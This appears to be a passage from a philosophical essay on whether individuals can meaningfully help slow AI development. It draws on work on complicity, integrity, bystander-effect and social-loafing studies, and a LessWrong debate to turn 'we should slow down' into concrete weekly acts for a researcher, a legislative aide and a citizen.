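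This fits how people describe their part in a successful campaign, but it is less clear why it should persuade anybody to join one. Fanciullo raises this problem in *What Is the Point of Helping?* If the men would be exactly as thirsty without a particular pint, it is hard to see what its owner achieves for them by "helping". Nefsky can answer that people care about playing a part in relieving thirst, but then the reason seems to concern the helper rather than the men.

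The account also gives little guidance on how much to do. Signing a petition passes the test whether it has 400 names or 990, and so does spending an evening collecting signatures from neighbours. If the citizen has one free evening, he needs to know which use of it would help more, so he must again consider how likely each is to have an effect and how large that effect would be.

### Taking part in what others do

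Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for it regardless of how much difference they make. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the raid would still have destroyed the city if any one of them had been absent. Kutz argues that each was nevertheless accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in it.

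Sinnott-Armstrong considers a broader principle, that people shouldn't do something if it makes them part of a group whose acts together cause harm. Against it, he describes an airport where everyone talks so loudly that some travellers miss their flights. He says that if the others are going to talk loudly anyway, it isn't wrong for one more person to do so. But people chatting at an airport aren't doing anything together, whereas the airmen were. A researcher at an AI company is more like the airmen in this respect. She writes code for the model, knowing that her colleagues are working on it too. If building it is wrong, she can't excuse herself by saying that it would have been finished without her.

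The citizen who pays for a chatbot is a harder case. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, finds it difficult to see a purchase as joining in a group's action, since a customer usually just wants the product. Katz argues instead that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong that would have happened anyway, and so make the buyer complicit. Budolfson is more doubtful. He says that if slack in the system means one purchase has no expected effect on a firm's earnings, it can't be expected to benefit the firm, and the claim that buyers support wrongdoing with their money is much weaker.

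Kutz's argument works best for the resignation, because it gives the researcher a reason to stop taking part. It gives much weaker support to the signature and the letter. A citizen who never uses AI and ignores every petition isn't taking part in the companies' work, so he is not complicit in it, yet he might have been able to help slow it down. The argument also doesn't settle what the researcher should do if her leaving would make matters worse.

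### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

In 1973, Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to find him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory's work will continue even if George refuses, and that the post will then go to a man with no scruples, who would do the research with greater zeal.

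If only the consequences count, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams argued that this reasoning leaves out people's special responsibility for what they themselves do. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the convictions he lives by. Williams thought it an attack on George's integrity to require him to set that conviction aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

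The researcher can't be as sure as George about who would replace her, so she has to estimate. Suppose she would advance a risky project by ten units a year, and her replacement by nine. Her refusal then slows the project by only one unit a year, plus whatever progress the company loses while it looks for somebody. If her replacement would advance the project by twelve, her refusal speeds it up by two units a year. Refusal is more effective when her skills are scarce than when many equally good candidates are available.

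If an employee of an AI company excuses the harm she does because a replacement would do it anyway, she has to apply the same reasoning to the good she does. Many people who work at AI companies say they stay because they make the models safer. But if their replacements would do the same safety work, the companies would be just as careful without them.

Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* examines pre-emption, in which one person's act makes no difference because someone else would otherwise have done something similar. This is a separate problem from contributions being too small to matter. George's research might do a great deal of damage, but his refusal would still prevent none of it.

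But even if each researcher is replaceable, all of them together may not be. A company that could replace any one of 100 specialists within a month might be unable to replace all 100. If 80 had already refused, the 81st refusal might leave a post that nobody could fill. So "someone else will do it" is partly a prediction about how many others will refuse, and it becomes more accurate as more people act on it instead of refusing.

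Williams's appeal to integrity has limits of its own. It gives George a reason because he already opposes the weapons. It gives a much weaker reason to the older colleague, who isn't keen on them but can live with the work, and to a researcher who is unsure whether her project is dangerous. The appeal also leaves unclear how much harm a person may allow for the sake of integrity. If George could take the post and quietly delay a weapon that would kill thousands, it would be hard to admire him for refusing. Williams didn't think such convictions always settle what a person should do. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams accepted that Jim probably should.

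For the researcher, the two kinds of reason can conflict. If her replacement would be just as careful, it makes little difference whether she stays or refuses, and she may reasonably let her convictions decide. But if she is one of the few people who would report a failed safety test, and someone would act on her report, she has a strong reason to stay even if staying goes against her convictions.

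### How far are individuals responsible for AI?

Of the works on futility and responsibility discussed here, only Persson and Hedlund's *The future of AI in our hands?* (2021) is about AI. They ask how moral responsibility for guiding AI in a beneficial direction should be divided among individuals, companies and governments. This responsibility is forward-looking, like Young's political responsibility. They take five principles from the debate over climate change and work out what each would imply for AI.

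| Principle | Who gets more responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | Big companies, international organisations and powerful governments |
| Desert | Whoever creates AI's risks or potential benefits, including people who work with it |
| Ability | Those with knowledge, money and power |
| Equality | Groups that have little say at present |
| Need | People who are most vulnerable to AI's effects |

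Under the first three principles, the researcher's company has more responsibility than the researcher, and the researcher has more than the citizen. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether someone who works with AI also has a greater responsibility as a consumer and voter.

In climate ethics, people often argue that equality and need are reasons for the poor to carry less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund are wary of saying this about AI, because responsibility brings influence as well as burdens, and telling vulnerable people that AI isn't their responsibility could become an excuse for ignoring them.

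They set conditions on any such responsibility. The first is that ought implies can. But ability can grow, so if there are good moral reasons for someone to take on more responsibility, that person may have a duty to learn, and others may have a duty to help. Responsibility also requires corresponding influence. An organisation can't sensibly make its board responsible for the finances and then forbid it to make decisions about money. Finally, people should help as far as they are able, but only if the burden on them is reasonable given what is at stake.

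The responsibilities they have in mind for citizens and consumers include avoiding apps that sell personal data to questionable businesses, and learning about the police's use of biased AI and protesting against it. They don't say that everyone must do these things. They conclude that companies and governments should probably bear the most responsibility, that individuals can bear some, and that assigning responsibility may require more specific goals than "guiding AI in a beneficial direction".

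The link between responsibility and influence is the most interesting part of Persson and Hedlund's argument, and also the weakest. In the board example, the people at the meeting who assign the responsibility can also grant the power, but those who tell the citizen that he is responsible for AI can't give him a say in when a company releases its next model. Persson and Hedlund would reply that those who have that power ought to share it. But until they do, the citizen's share of the responsibility stays small, on the principle that responsibility requires ability.

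They also suggest that leaving individuals out altogether might be more effective, but they don't try to settle the question. The answer probably depends on the act. Switching to a more expensive chatbot costs the citizen money every month, and the company he leaves can easily absorb the loss. Writing to his legislator takes an hour, and if few people write about AI, an aide may well read the letter.

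## Does addressing people as "we" move them to act?

Someone who agrees that "we should slow down" can still leave the work to others who agree. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied this behavior, mostly by staging emergencies and varying how many people seem able to help. These experiments test whether people respond less to a call for help when others can hear it too, though they don't compare the word "we" with "you".

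### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping, an account researchers have since questioned. Commentators at the time blamed the apathy of city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested another explanation, that each witness held back because there were other witnesses.

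Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he wouldn't be listening. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The real student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. They timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

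| Other listeners, as she believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the victim fell silent | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do. When others were listening too, each student had only a share of the responsibility and of any blame, and could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help. The students said the other listeners had not affected what they did, so people may be poor at noticing this effect on themselves.

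The groups were small, but many later studies found the same tendency. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, people with others present helped less than people who were alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference is much smaller than the one between 85 and 31 per cent.

The bystander effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew one another. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

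Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly than a less dangerous one. If so, "we should slow down" is most likely to fail with readers who aren't sure that AI is dangerous, since they may take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) instead attribute the bystander effect to distress, which they argue increases when other bystanders are present and makes some people freeze or withdraw. On their account, the effect may be weaker for someone who reads about AI at home and has all week to respond.

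### Do people try less hard in a group?

People also put in less effort when they share a task. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked eight groups of six male students to clap and shout as loudly as they could, both alone and together. On average, each student produced 71 per cent as much sound pressure in a pair as he did alone, 51 per cent in a group of four and 40 per cent in a group of six.

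These figures are very close to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the group, which gives 71, 50 and 41 per cent for groups of two, four and six. If each person's output falls this way, the group's total grows only with the square root of its size, so six people make about 2.4 times as much noise as one. The results fit Latané's earlier proposal that the pressure of a request from outside a group divides among its members.

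But some of the loss would occur even if everyone tried just as hard, because sound waves can cancel each other out and people don't all shout at the same instant. An earlier experiment by Ingham and colleagues, which Latané and colleagues describe, avoided this problem. Blindfolded participants pulled a rope alone while believing that others were pulling with them. They pulled at 90 per cent of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner and at 85 per cent when they believed they had two to six.

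The difference matters for an appeal to a very large public. If the square-root pattern continued, each of a million people would do a thousandth of what they would do alone. The rope-pullers' effort fell much less and hardly changed after the second partner. That result is less discouraging, though neither experiment can show what would happen among a million people.

Whether people act also depends partly on what they think of the rest of the group. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* describes research by Kerr in which participants sharply reduced their effort if they thought their partner was capable but lazy. Someone who believes that the AI companies could slow down but won't may likewise be less willing to make sacrifices herself.

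Still, the students had little reason to care how loudly their group shouted, while people who think AI threatens their jobs or their children have a reason to try hard.

### When is one helper enough?

Even if each person is less likely to help in a crowd, somebody may be more likely to help because more people are present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Helping included making calming gestures, holding an aggressor back and consoling a victim. At least one bystander helped in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10 per cent.

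The footage came from inner-city areas with many bars, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The study also doesn't show that the seizure experiment was wrong, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to help when others were present than when alone. On average, there were about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them helped.

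The seizure experiment had a similar result when measured by whether the victim got help instead of whether each student helped. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is each listener's chance of helping. With five listeners who each had a 31 per cent chance of helping before the victim fell silent, he had an 84 per cent chance of getting help by then, compared with 85 per cent with a single listener. However, he was likely to wait longer for help with five listeners.

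These figures are reassuring only because one helper was enough, and they would be much less so if a rescue needed several people. The table is based on the assumption that the five decide independently.

| Helpers needed, out of five people | Chance of enough help if each is as willing as a lone listener (85%) | Chance if each is as willing as one who thinks four others are listening (31%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
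| One | Almost 100% | 84% |
| Two | Over 99% | 49% |
| Four | 84% | 3% |

In Held's subway example, it takes two passengers to stop the attacker. A demand for audits that takes effect only when 600 of 1,000 employees sign needs far more people to act. When success depends on that many people, a moderate fall in each person's willingness can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. But one employee who reports a failed safety test may be enough to stop a release, and in that case it helps if many people have seen the result.

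### Does stressing the collective problem help?

In tests reported in *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors*, Obradovich and Guenther (2016) found little support for advising climate campaigners to speak to each person about his or her own responsibility, although the points above might suggest that advice.

Their first experiment involved 1,215 people on the mailing list of the National Audubon Society, an American conservation group. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write a short paragraph on one of three subjects. One group wrote about how they personally caused climate change, another about the sources of the emissions that people "collectively" produce, and a control group about their daily routine. Everyone then had a 1 in 100 chance of winning $100, and said how much they would give to Audubon's climate work if they won. The second experiment repeated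 this with 304 online workers who had no connection to Audubon.

| Extra amount that people gave after the collective essay | Audubon members | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with the control group | $5.55 (*p* = 0.028) | $6.60 (*p* = 0.054) |
| Compared with the personal essay | More, but not clearly so (*p* = 0.076) | About $7 (*p* = 0.036) |

The *p* values give the chance of a difference at least this large if the essays had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, and two of the four results don't meet that threshold, but the evidence is stronger when Obradovich and Guenther pool the two experiments. The increase was about 7 per cent among the Audubon members and about 50 per cent among the online workers. More than half of the Audubon members offered the full $100, which left little room for an essay to raise their donations. When most of the online workers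 answered again about two days later, the collective group still offered $6.80 more than the personal group.

The personal essay didn't significantly change what people gave in either sample. In a third experiment, with 451 other online workers, those who wrote the collective essay were more willing to reduce their own emissions than those who wrote the personal one, and the control group fell in between.

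This is limited evidence about the effect of addressing people as "we". Participants writing the personal essay answered "In what ways do you cause climate change?", and those writing the collective one answered "In what ways is climate change caused?" Neither question contained the word "we", and both concerned who causes the problem, not who ought to solve it. The participants believed in climate change more than Americans in general do, and they were giving away money they would probably never receive. Obradovich and Guenther also point out that writing an essay differs from reading a campaign's appeal.

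More importantly, every participant then got the same individual request, to name a sum of money. The experiments suggest that describing a problem as collective can help before asking each person to do something specific. They don't show that "we should do something about the climate" would have raised any money without that request.

Howe, Carr and Walton's *Normative appeals motivate people to contribute to collective action problems* (2021) came closer to testing "we". Some of their appeals told people what others were doing and invited them to work with those others towards a common goal. Across six experiments, such appeals led people to give more to charity, use fewer paper towels and take more interest in reducing their carbon emissions. Appeals that gave the same information without the invitation were less effective.

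### What "we" can do that "you" cannot

"We should slow down" implies that the speaker accepts the demand too, while "You should slow down" sets the speaker apart from the people who have to act and gives a hearer no reason to think anyone else is worried. If many people say "we should slow down", each hearer learns that the concern is widely shared. A hunter in a stag hunt needs this kind of information about her partner. The economists Dal Bó and Dal Bó found that moral appeals can increase cooperation partly by changing what people expect others to do and partly by changing what they want to do themselves.

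Saying "we" also invites hearers to count themselves as members of a group, even one that barely exists yet. Barack Obama's slogan "Yes we can" let any listener join simply by agreeing with it, while "Yes you can" would have sounded like advice about a personal goal. Such an invitation may also prompt team reasoning.

The word "we" can also mislead. Indonesian distinguishes a "we" that includes the listener (*kita*) from one that doesn't (*kami*), but English uses the same word for both. If an employee of an AI company says on television that "we should slow down", a citizen could reasonably take "we" to mean the company and conclude that the matter is being dealt with. A speaker can also say "we" on behalf of people who disagree.

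"We should slow down" also implies that we are not slowing down. This may discourage a researcher who would act if her colleagues did. She would learn more from "Forty people in this building have asked for outside audits, and we'd like you to join us." From that she learns how many others are willing, that she is included in the group, and what she can do.

### From emergencies to AI policy

The students in the seizure experiment couldn't talk to each other, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract the spreading of responsibility. People who worry about AI can talk to one another for months, and the researcher knows her colleagues. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people said they would be less likely to call the police or help the victim if there were other witnesses, but just as likely to ask somebody else for help. A large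 audience may therefore discourage people less from recruiting others than from acting directly, though what people say about an imagined scene is weak evidence of what they would do.

Other people's expertise may discourage action more in AI than in most emergencies. According to *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they noticed someone more competent nearby. A citizen who hears that "we" must make AI safe can easily think of people better qualified to do it.

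But people can leave the technical work to experts and still ask for it to be done. Darley and Latané told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure. Five students are too few to prove much, but they needed no medical skill to report it. Similarly, a citizen can write to a legislator to ask for a law on safety testing without knowing how to test a model.

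The donation experiments are also limited as evidence about AI because they asked for so little. Participants gave up part of a prize they had a 1 in 100 chance of winning, while a researcher who resigns gives up her salary. A collective appeal that persuades people to give a few dollars might have no effect on her. It is more likely to work on the citizen, if it asks for something as small and definite as a letter.

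A campaign could test this cheaply by splitting its mailing list at random. Half the people would get a message that begins "We should slow down", and the other half would get one that begins "You can help slow AI down". Both messages would make the same request, and the campaign would then ask the aide's office how many letters each version produced.

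## What can one person control, and what can they only try to influence?

A citizen who hears "we should slow down" has to work out what to do himself, unlike one who is asked to write a letter. Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI risk, discussed this difference in the comments on *Ethical Design Patterns*, an essay Anna Salamon posted there on 30 September 2025. Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning.

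Salamon compares ethics to programming. Nobody can keep track of every interaction in a large program, so programmers use *design patterns*, which are well-tried ways of arranging code that keep it understandable. She thinks people who try to improve society by calculating the consequences of each act have a similar problem, because acts often backfire. Her examples include price controls and, as far as she can tell, many efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Moral rules of thumb such as "tell the truth" make it easier to act with predictable results.

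People sometimes invent such rules on purpose. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group, popularised "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" and the idea of a designated driver. Salamon also discusses the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more housing. It has made people indignant on behalf of young families who can't afford a home and taught them that building more homes lowers prices. She counts this as a partial success. The movement still needs memorable phrases and something to say to homeowners whose savings depend on high prices.

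For AI, Salamon would like people to accept that if most experts think something has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, "we probably shouldn't let companies build it". Even she finds it hard to support this rule wholeheartedly. She thinks this is because it conflicts with other rules people value, such as not giving governments control of technology and taking seriously any invention that might save billions of lives. She wants rules that let people respect both sides, much as having a designated driver lets people drink and still get home.

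### Five minutes a week

One commenter on *Ethical Design Patterns* suggested that part of the trouble was the word "we". The commenter wasn't sure who it meant, and noted that the examples about drunk driving and housing had no such "we". A good rule tells you what to do, so people can say whether they followed the rule about drunk friends last week. "We should" is largely a statement about what the speaker thinks other people should do.

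Another participant replied that people sometimes need to influence things they don't control. Nobody can be sure of influencing an AI company, but anyone can ask themselves, "Have I spent five uninterrupted minutes this week thinking about how I could influence AI policy?" The participant wasn't sure this was the best idea and asked for other ways to turn "We should..." into something a person can do.

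The first commenter answered that citizens don't directly control housing policy either, yet Salamon had found things for them to do. The commenter said people should look for a theory of change that explains how something they control would lead to the result. For example, they could tell everyone they meet that there is a good chance AI will cause human extinction.

The housing example supports this less well than the commenter thought. Salamon's list for housing consists of feelings and beliefs, and nobody can say whether they spent last week "applying" the belief that more building lowers prices. To act on that belief, a resident still needs to know, for example, that the council will vote on a block of flats on Tuesday and that the public may speak. The drunk-driving slogans come much closer to telling people what to do.

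The five-minute proposal passes the yes-or-no test, and it suits almost anybody because it requires only thought. *Ethics of AI-based invention* is similarly modest. In it, Andy Matuschak explores how he himself ought to act, and his only "ought" for other technologists is to consider the problem carefully. This seems about as much as a writer can ask of strangers without knowing their jobs. But a person could think for five minutes every week for a year without taking any other action.

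### Epictetus and the archer

The *Handbook* of Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher of the first and second centuries, begins by distinguishing what is up to us from what is not. Epictetus held that our judgements, impulses, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, possessions, reputations and public offices are not. He warned that people who treat things that are not up to them as their own will be frustrated and will blame others.

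He drew the line so strictly that even sending a letter isn't entirely up to the citizen, because he might break his wrist or the post might lose the letter. Only the decision to write is up to him. The Stoics were this strict because they wanted happiness to depend on nothing that bad luck could take away. Someone who wants to know what to do about AI can use a looser standard.

In Cicero's *On Ends* (45 BC), Cato, who speaks for the Stoics, describes an archer who does everything he can to shoot straight. Cato says that doing this is the archer's ultimate purpose, while hitting the target is something to "select" but not to desire. If a gust of wind carries a perfect shot off course, the archer has still done all that was up to him.

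The citizen needn't adopt Cato's attitude to the target. He presumably wants AI development to slow down, and would be right to feel disappointed if it didn't. But the example also shows that an act someone controls can depend on a result they don't control. The archer has to look at the target to aim, and has to aim differently if the target moves. Thinking about AI policy for five minutes is a little like drawing the bow before deciding where to shoot.

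### How much control does one person have?

A *controllable action* is something a person will do if they decide to, whatever others decide. An *influence sought* is a change in other people's decisions that a person aims for but cannot bring about just by deciding to. Sending a letter to a legislator is a controllable action, at least for practical purposes, and the change of mind it is meant to produce is an influence sought.

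Many things fall between these, and people control them to some degree. One way to measure the degree is to compare how likely something is if a person tries to bring it about with how likely it is if she doesn't. Suppose the researcher has found a fault in her company's safety tests and is deciding whether to write a memo about it. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What might happen | Chance if she tries | Chance if she doesn't | Difference |
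| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She sends the memo | 99% | 0% | 99 points |
| Her manager reads it | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| The people who approve releases discuss the fault | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| The company delays the release | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| The whole industry slows down | 1% | 1% | Almost none |

The difference between the two chances matters more than the chance that she gets what she wants. If the company were 95 per cent likely to delay the release whatever she did, she would probably get the delay she wanted, but she would have no control over it.

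Even the top row falls short of 100 per cent, because she might fall ill or lose her nerve. A commenter on *Ethical Design Patterns* noted that addictions, biases and ignorance limit people's control over their own actions. So there is no sharp line between control and influence. The practical test is whether she can reasonably plan on something happening once she has decided on it.

These numbers can also change with her skill and position. A memo that lets a busy reader reproduce the fault in ten minutes is harder to ignore than a vague description. If she joined the group that approves releases, she could put the fault on its agenda herself.

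Allies can make an even larger difference. In the team of six, the project stalls only if everyone refuses to continue. If nobody has spoken about it, the chance that the other five will refuse on the same day as the researcher is close to zero. But suppose each has promised to refuse if she does, and each is 95 per cent likely to keep the promise. If they act independently, the chance that all five will refuse is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. She still doesn't control her colleagues, but her refusal now has a good chance of stopping the project.

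Other people's rules also affect what a person controls. Salamon gives the example of buying tea, which she can now make whenever she likes. This works reliably because people have established property rights, which stop her plans for the tea from conflicting with anyone else's. Similarly, a researcher who can lawfully report a fault to a regulator without losing her job controls more than one who can't. The aide could help write the law that protects the researcher, which would let her and many other employees do more.

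### Does responsibility end where control does?

In 2022 two LessWrong members who post as Valentine and TsviBT disagreed about this. Valentine had argued that ideologies and institutions behave like creatures with their own aims and recruit people's minds to serve them. He thought that telling people they must save the world from AI often frightens them into serving one of these creatures and makes it harder for them to think.

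Valentine treats responsibility as a fact about what someone has the power to choose. He is responsible for how his fingers move, but not for who becomes president. Making AI safe is therefore not any individual's job. In his view, only individuals make choices, so a "should" addressed to anything larger is incoherent. He adds that people often use "should" even about themselves without checking whether they can do the thing. Someone who keeps saying he should exercise but never manages to is causing himself pointless pain.

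He objected to using the fear of death to pressure people into collective action, but not to people choosing to work on the technical problem of making AI do what humans intend.

TsviBT agreed that this kind of pressure rarely helps anyone do good research, but replied that people can take on roles in a shared task. If two people are moving a table, each can have the job of carrying one end, although neither can move the table alone. TsviBT also thought that a "should" often reflects something the person cares about. The man who says he should exercise may be feeling sluggish and wanting to move, and it would be a mistake to teach him to distrust that conclusion just because he hasn't acted on it yet.

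They also disagreed over the example of a toddler having a tantrum. Valentine said that the toddler isn't responsible for calming down, because the toddler can't do it. In Valentine's view, the responsibility falls to the adults nearby, unless they have never learned how to calm a toddler, in which case they can't be responsible either. TsviBT pointed out that people also use "responsibility" to mean taking on a task. Somebody takes responsibility for calming the toddler, so everybody else leaves. If that person then fails, nobody more capable is there to help because that person had taken on the task.

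TsviBT's use of the word seems more helpful for shared work. If the researcher volunteers to follow up every failed safety test, her colleagues will stop doing so. If she turns out to lack the time or the authority, she can't say that the tests were never her responsibility. She should at least tell her colleagues, so that one of them can take over. Valentine's definition leaves out this duty because it covers only what she can do herself, not what others have stopped doing because of her.

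Valentine's definition also lets people escape responsibility too easily by remaining unable to do things. An adult who looks after children every day and never learns how to calm one has made a choice, even if he can't do anything about today's tantrum. Persson and Hedlund's point that people may have a duty to learn applies here too.

TsviBT's other argument was that small numbers of people come up with ideas, and ideas can have large effects. In a possible example from *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon says few people were willing to consider slowing down AI until Katja Grace published an essay about it in late 2022. Salamon suspects the essay changed this partly because Grace took care to show how slowing down could fit with people's other values, such as opposing totalitarianism and not quarrelling with friends who work at AI companies.

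If Salamon is right, one person's essay affected what many others were willing to say. But this is one observer's impression, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few weeks before, so people were already paying more attention to AI. Grace could decide whether to publish and how carefully to argue. A writer who does the same today should expect much less effect, since most essays persuade hardly anybody. Still, an essay might reach many people, so a person may be able to influence more than they can act on directly.

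Valentine is right that it makes little sense to blame the citizen for the speed of AI development, but the citizen can still have responsibilities connected with it. He can take on a role, learn something useful, or try to persuade somebody, and he can be at fault for refusing to do any of these.

### Three steps from "we should" to this week

Someone who agrees that "we should slow AI development" could find something to do about it in three steps:

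1. State the result you want, precisely enough that you could tell if it happened.
2. Work out whose decision would bring it about, and what might change that decision.
3. Choose an act that might help to change it and that you can do this week, whatever anyone else decides.

Betker's "we should slow down" has a problem at step 2, because nobody decides the overall pace of AI development. The remedy is to return to step 1 and choose a smaller result that somebody does decide. One candidate is independent safety testing, which could delay the release of a dangerous model. That wouldn't be a general slowdown, and anyone who chooses it should admit that they are now aiming for less.

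Suppose all three readers settle on independent testing, and the citizen happens to live in the district that the aide's legislator represents.

| | Researcher | Aide | Citizen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result wanted | Outside experts test the company's next model before release | The legislator proposes a law that requires such tests | The legislator supports the proposal |
| Who decides | The executive who approves releases | The legislator | The legislator |
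| What might change the decision | Evidence that the company's own tests miss things | A clause that is ready to use, with answers to likely objections | Learning that voters in the district care |
| Act for this week | Write up one fault that the tests missed, and send it to the executive | Draft the clause and a one-page briefing | Write to the legislator's office and ask for her position on mandatory testing |

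Describing a specific fault is more likely to influence the executive than a general memo about the dangers of AI, since the executive has probably read several of those. One commenter on *Ethical Design Patterns* argued that nobody will believe experts who warn that AI might kill everyone unless those experts stop building it. That overstates the case, but the executive may still doubt a researcher who warns about AI while helping to build it. The executive can check a specific fault without having to decide whether the researcher is sincere.

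The aide has the most direct route to a decision because he can speak to the legislator who makes it. He can write the clause without being asked, but he can't propose it to the legislature himself. If the legislator has said she won't propose anything on AI this year, he needs a smaller goal, such as persuading her to ask a company at a hearing about outside testing.

The citizen's letter has to pass through more stages. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the aide reads it closely, a 10 per cent chance that he then mentions it to the legislator, and a 5 per cent chance that this changes her position. The letter then has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent chance of working, or 1 in 400. If the citizen visits the office and talks to the aide in person, the first chance rises to 100 per cent, and the second perhaps to 40 per cent. The visit then has a 1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 per cent chance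 of working, or 1 in 50. These numbers are guesses, which experiments on lobbying can improve, but listing the stages shows the citizen where extra effort might help.

One person may control what another can only influence. A citizen can't ensure that a legislator hears about his letter, but her aide can put it in her briefing. The aide can't discover what an AI company's tests missed, but a researcher there who already knows could tell him, if her contract and the law allow it.

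The suggestion in the LessWrong thread to tell everyone you meet about the risk of extinction satisfies step 3, because the citizen can do it, but skips step 2, because it doesn't identify whose decision it would change. Telling a neighbour about the risk and then asking her to write to the same legislator is a better plan, because he knows what he hopes she will do.

### Is it manipulative to look for what moves people?

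Asking what might change someone's decision can sound like asking how to manipulate them. Salamon's examples of acts that may well backfire include pressuring a relative and running a well-funded campaign to pressure the public. A commenter on *Ethical Design Patterns* defined manipulation as pushing on a group without being open to its pushing back, and predicted that it backfires when the group notices.

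This suggests a limit on step 2. When the researcher sends her evidence to the executive, she should be willing to hear that outside experts have already found the fault and the company has fixed it. If she would keep pressing him no matter what he answered, she isn't really offering him a reason. She can't control everything about other people's decisions, and she wouldn't be entitled to even if she could.

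If she is open to an answer, she may also learn that she named the wrong person in step 2. The executive may tell her, for example, that he supports outside testing but that the legal department won't share the model with anyone outside the company.

### Could the act become a ritual?

People who judge themselves only by what they control may stop caring whether their actions work. Plutarch, a Greek writer who opposed the Stoics, mocked them for this about 1,900 years ago. He said they were like an archer whose goal was to do everything in his power to hit the target, rather than to hit it.

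This complaint applies to the five-minute proposal. It is easy to do and feels responsible, so someone who does it every Sunday evening might come to think of it as their contribution to AI safety. The three steps can go wrong in the same way if the citizen sends the same letter every month because "write to the legislator" is on his list.

An archer quickly sees where his arrow landed and adjusts his aim after a miss. The citizen may wait months for a reply that tells him nothing, so he has to arrange some way of finding out whether his efforts are working.

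The five minutes would be more useful if they had to end with a decision. The citizen could ask whether he wrote down one thing to do next and the name of the person it should affect, instead of whether he thought about AI policy this week. That is still a yes-or-no question about something he controls, but it is harder to answer yes if he only daydreamed.

### Does it let people off too lightly?

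People who are free to choose how they act will probably choose something comfortable. A citizen might write a letter, feel that he has done his part, and forget about AI until the next year, and a researcher might send a memo when she could have resigned.

But the definition of a controllable action includes difficult ones. The researcher can resign this week, whatever anyone else decides, and she can turn down a bonus or refuse to sign off on a test she thinks inadequate. If she leaves these off her list, it is because of what she would lose by doing them, since all of them are within her control. She may have good reasons for staying, but she can't claim that she had no choice.

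The three steps can stop her from counting a single act as her whole duty, because the result she wrote down in step 1 will usually still not have happened. They don't determine how much she ought to do. That requires some other basis, such as Young's grounds of power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Asking what one can do "this week" may also favour small acts over large ones that take years. The aide might do more good by spending two years learning how AI companies test their models than by drafting a clause that he only half understands. He can choose that plan as long as he starts it this week, perhaps by asking someone who tests models what to read and signing up for a course. Asking the question again each week then helps him check that he is learning and hasn't just postponed everything until he feels ready.

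### What about acts that only work together?

More seriously, the requirement that a person can do the act "whatever anyone else decides" seems to steer people away from joint action, where what is worth doing depends on what others do.

In the rescue with three rooms, Agnetha and Benny would save one child each if they each looked for something useful to do alone, but together they could save the three in room C. Similarly, a thousand employees who each look for something useful to do alone could write a thousand separate memos and never demand the audits they could win together.

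The steps can avoid this if people distinguish between doing an act and having it succeed. Agnetha can walk to room C whatever Benny decides, although she can't save anyone there without him. Step 3 requires only that she be able to do the act. Step 2 is to identify whose decision matters, and here it is Benny's. If she has time to shout "Come to C!" before she sets off, she should obviously do that first.

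This week, a researcher might ask five colleagues whether they would sign a demand for audits. The researcher can ask even if all five say no. This agrees with Lawford-Smith's point that a person can signal alone, even when the joint result needs many people. TsviBT's idea of a role adds that when two people want to move a table, it helps to say which end you intend to lift.

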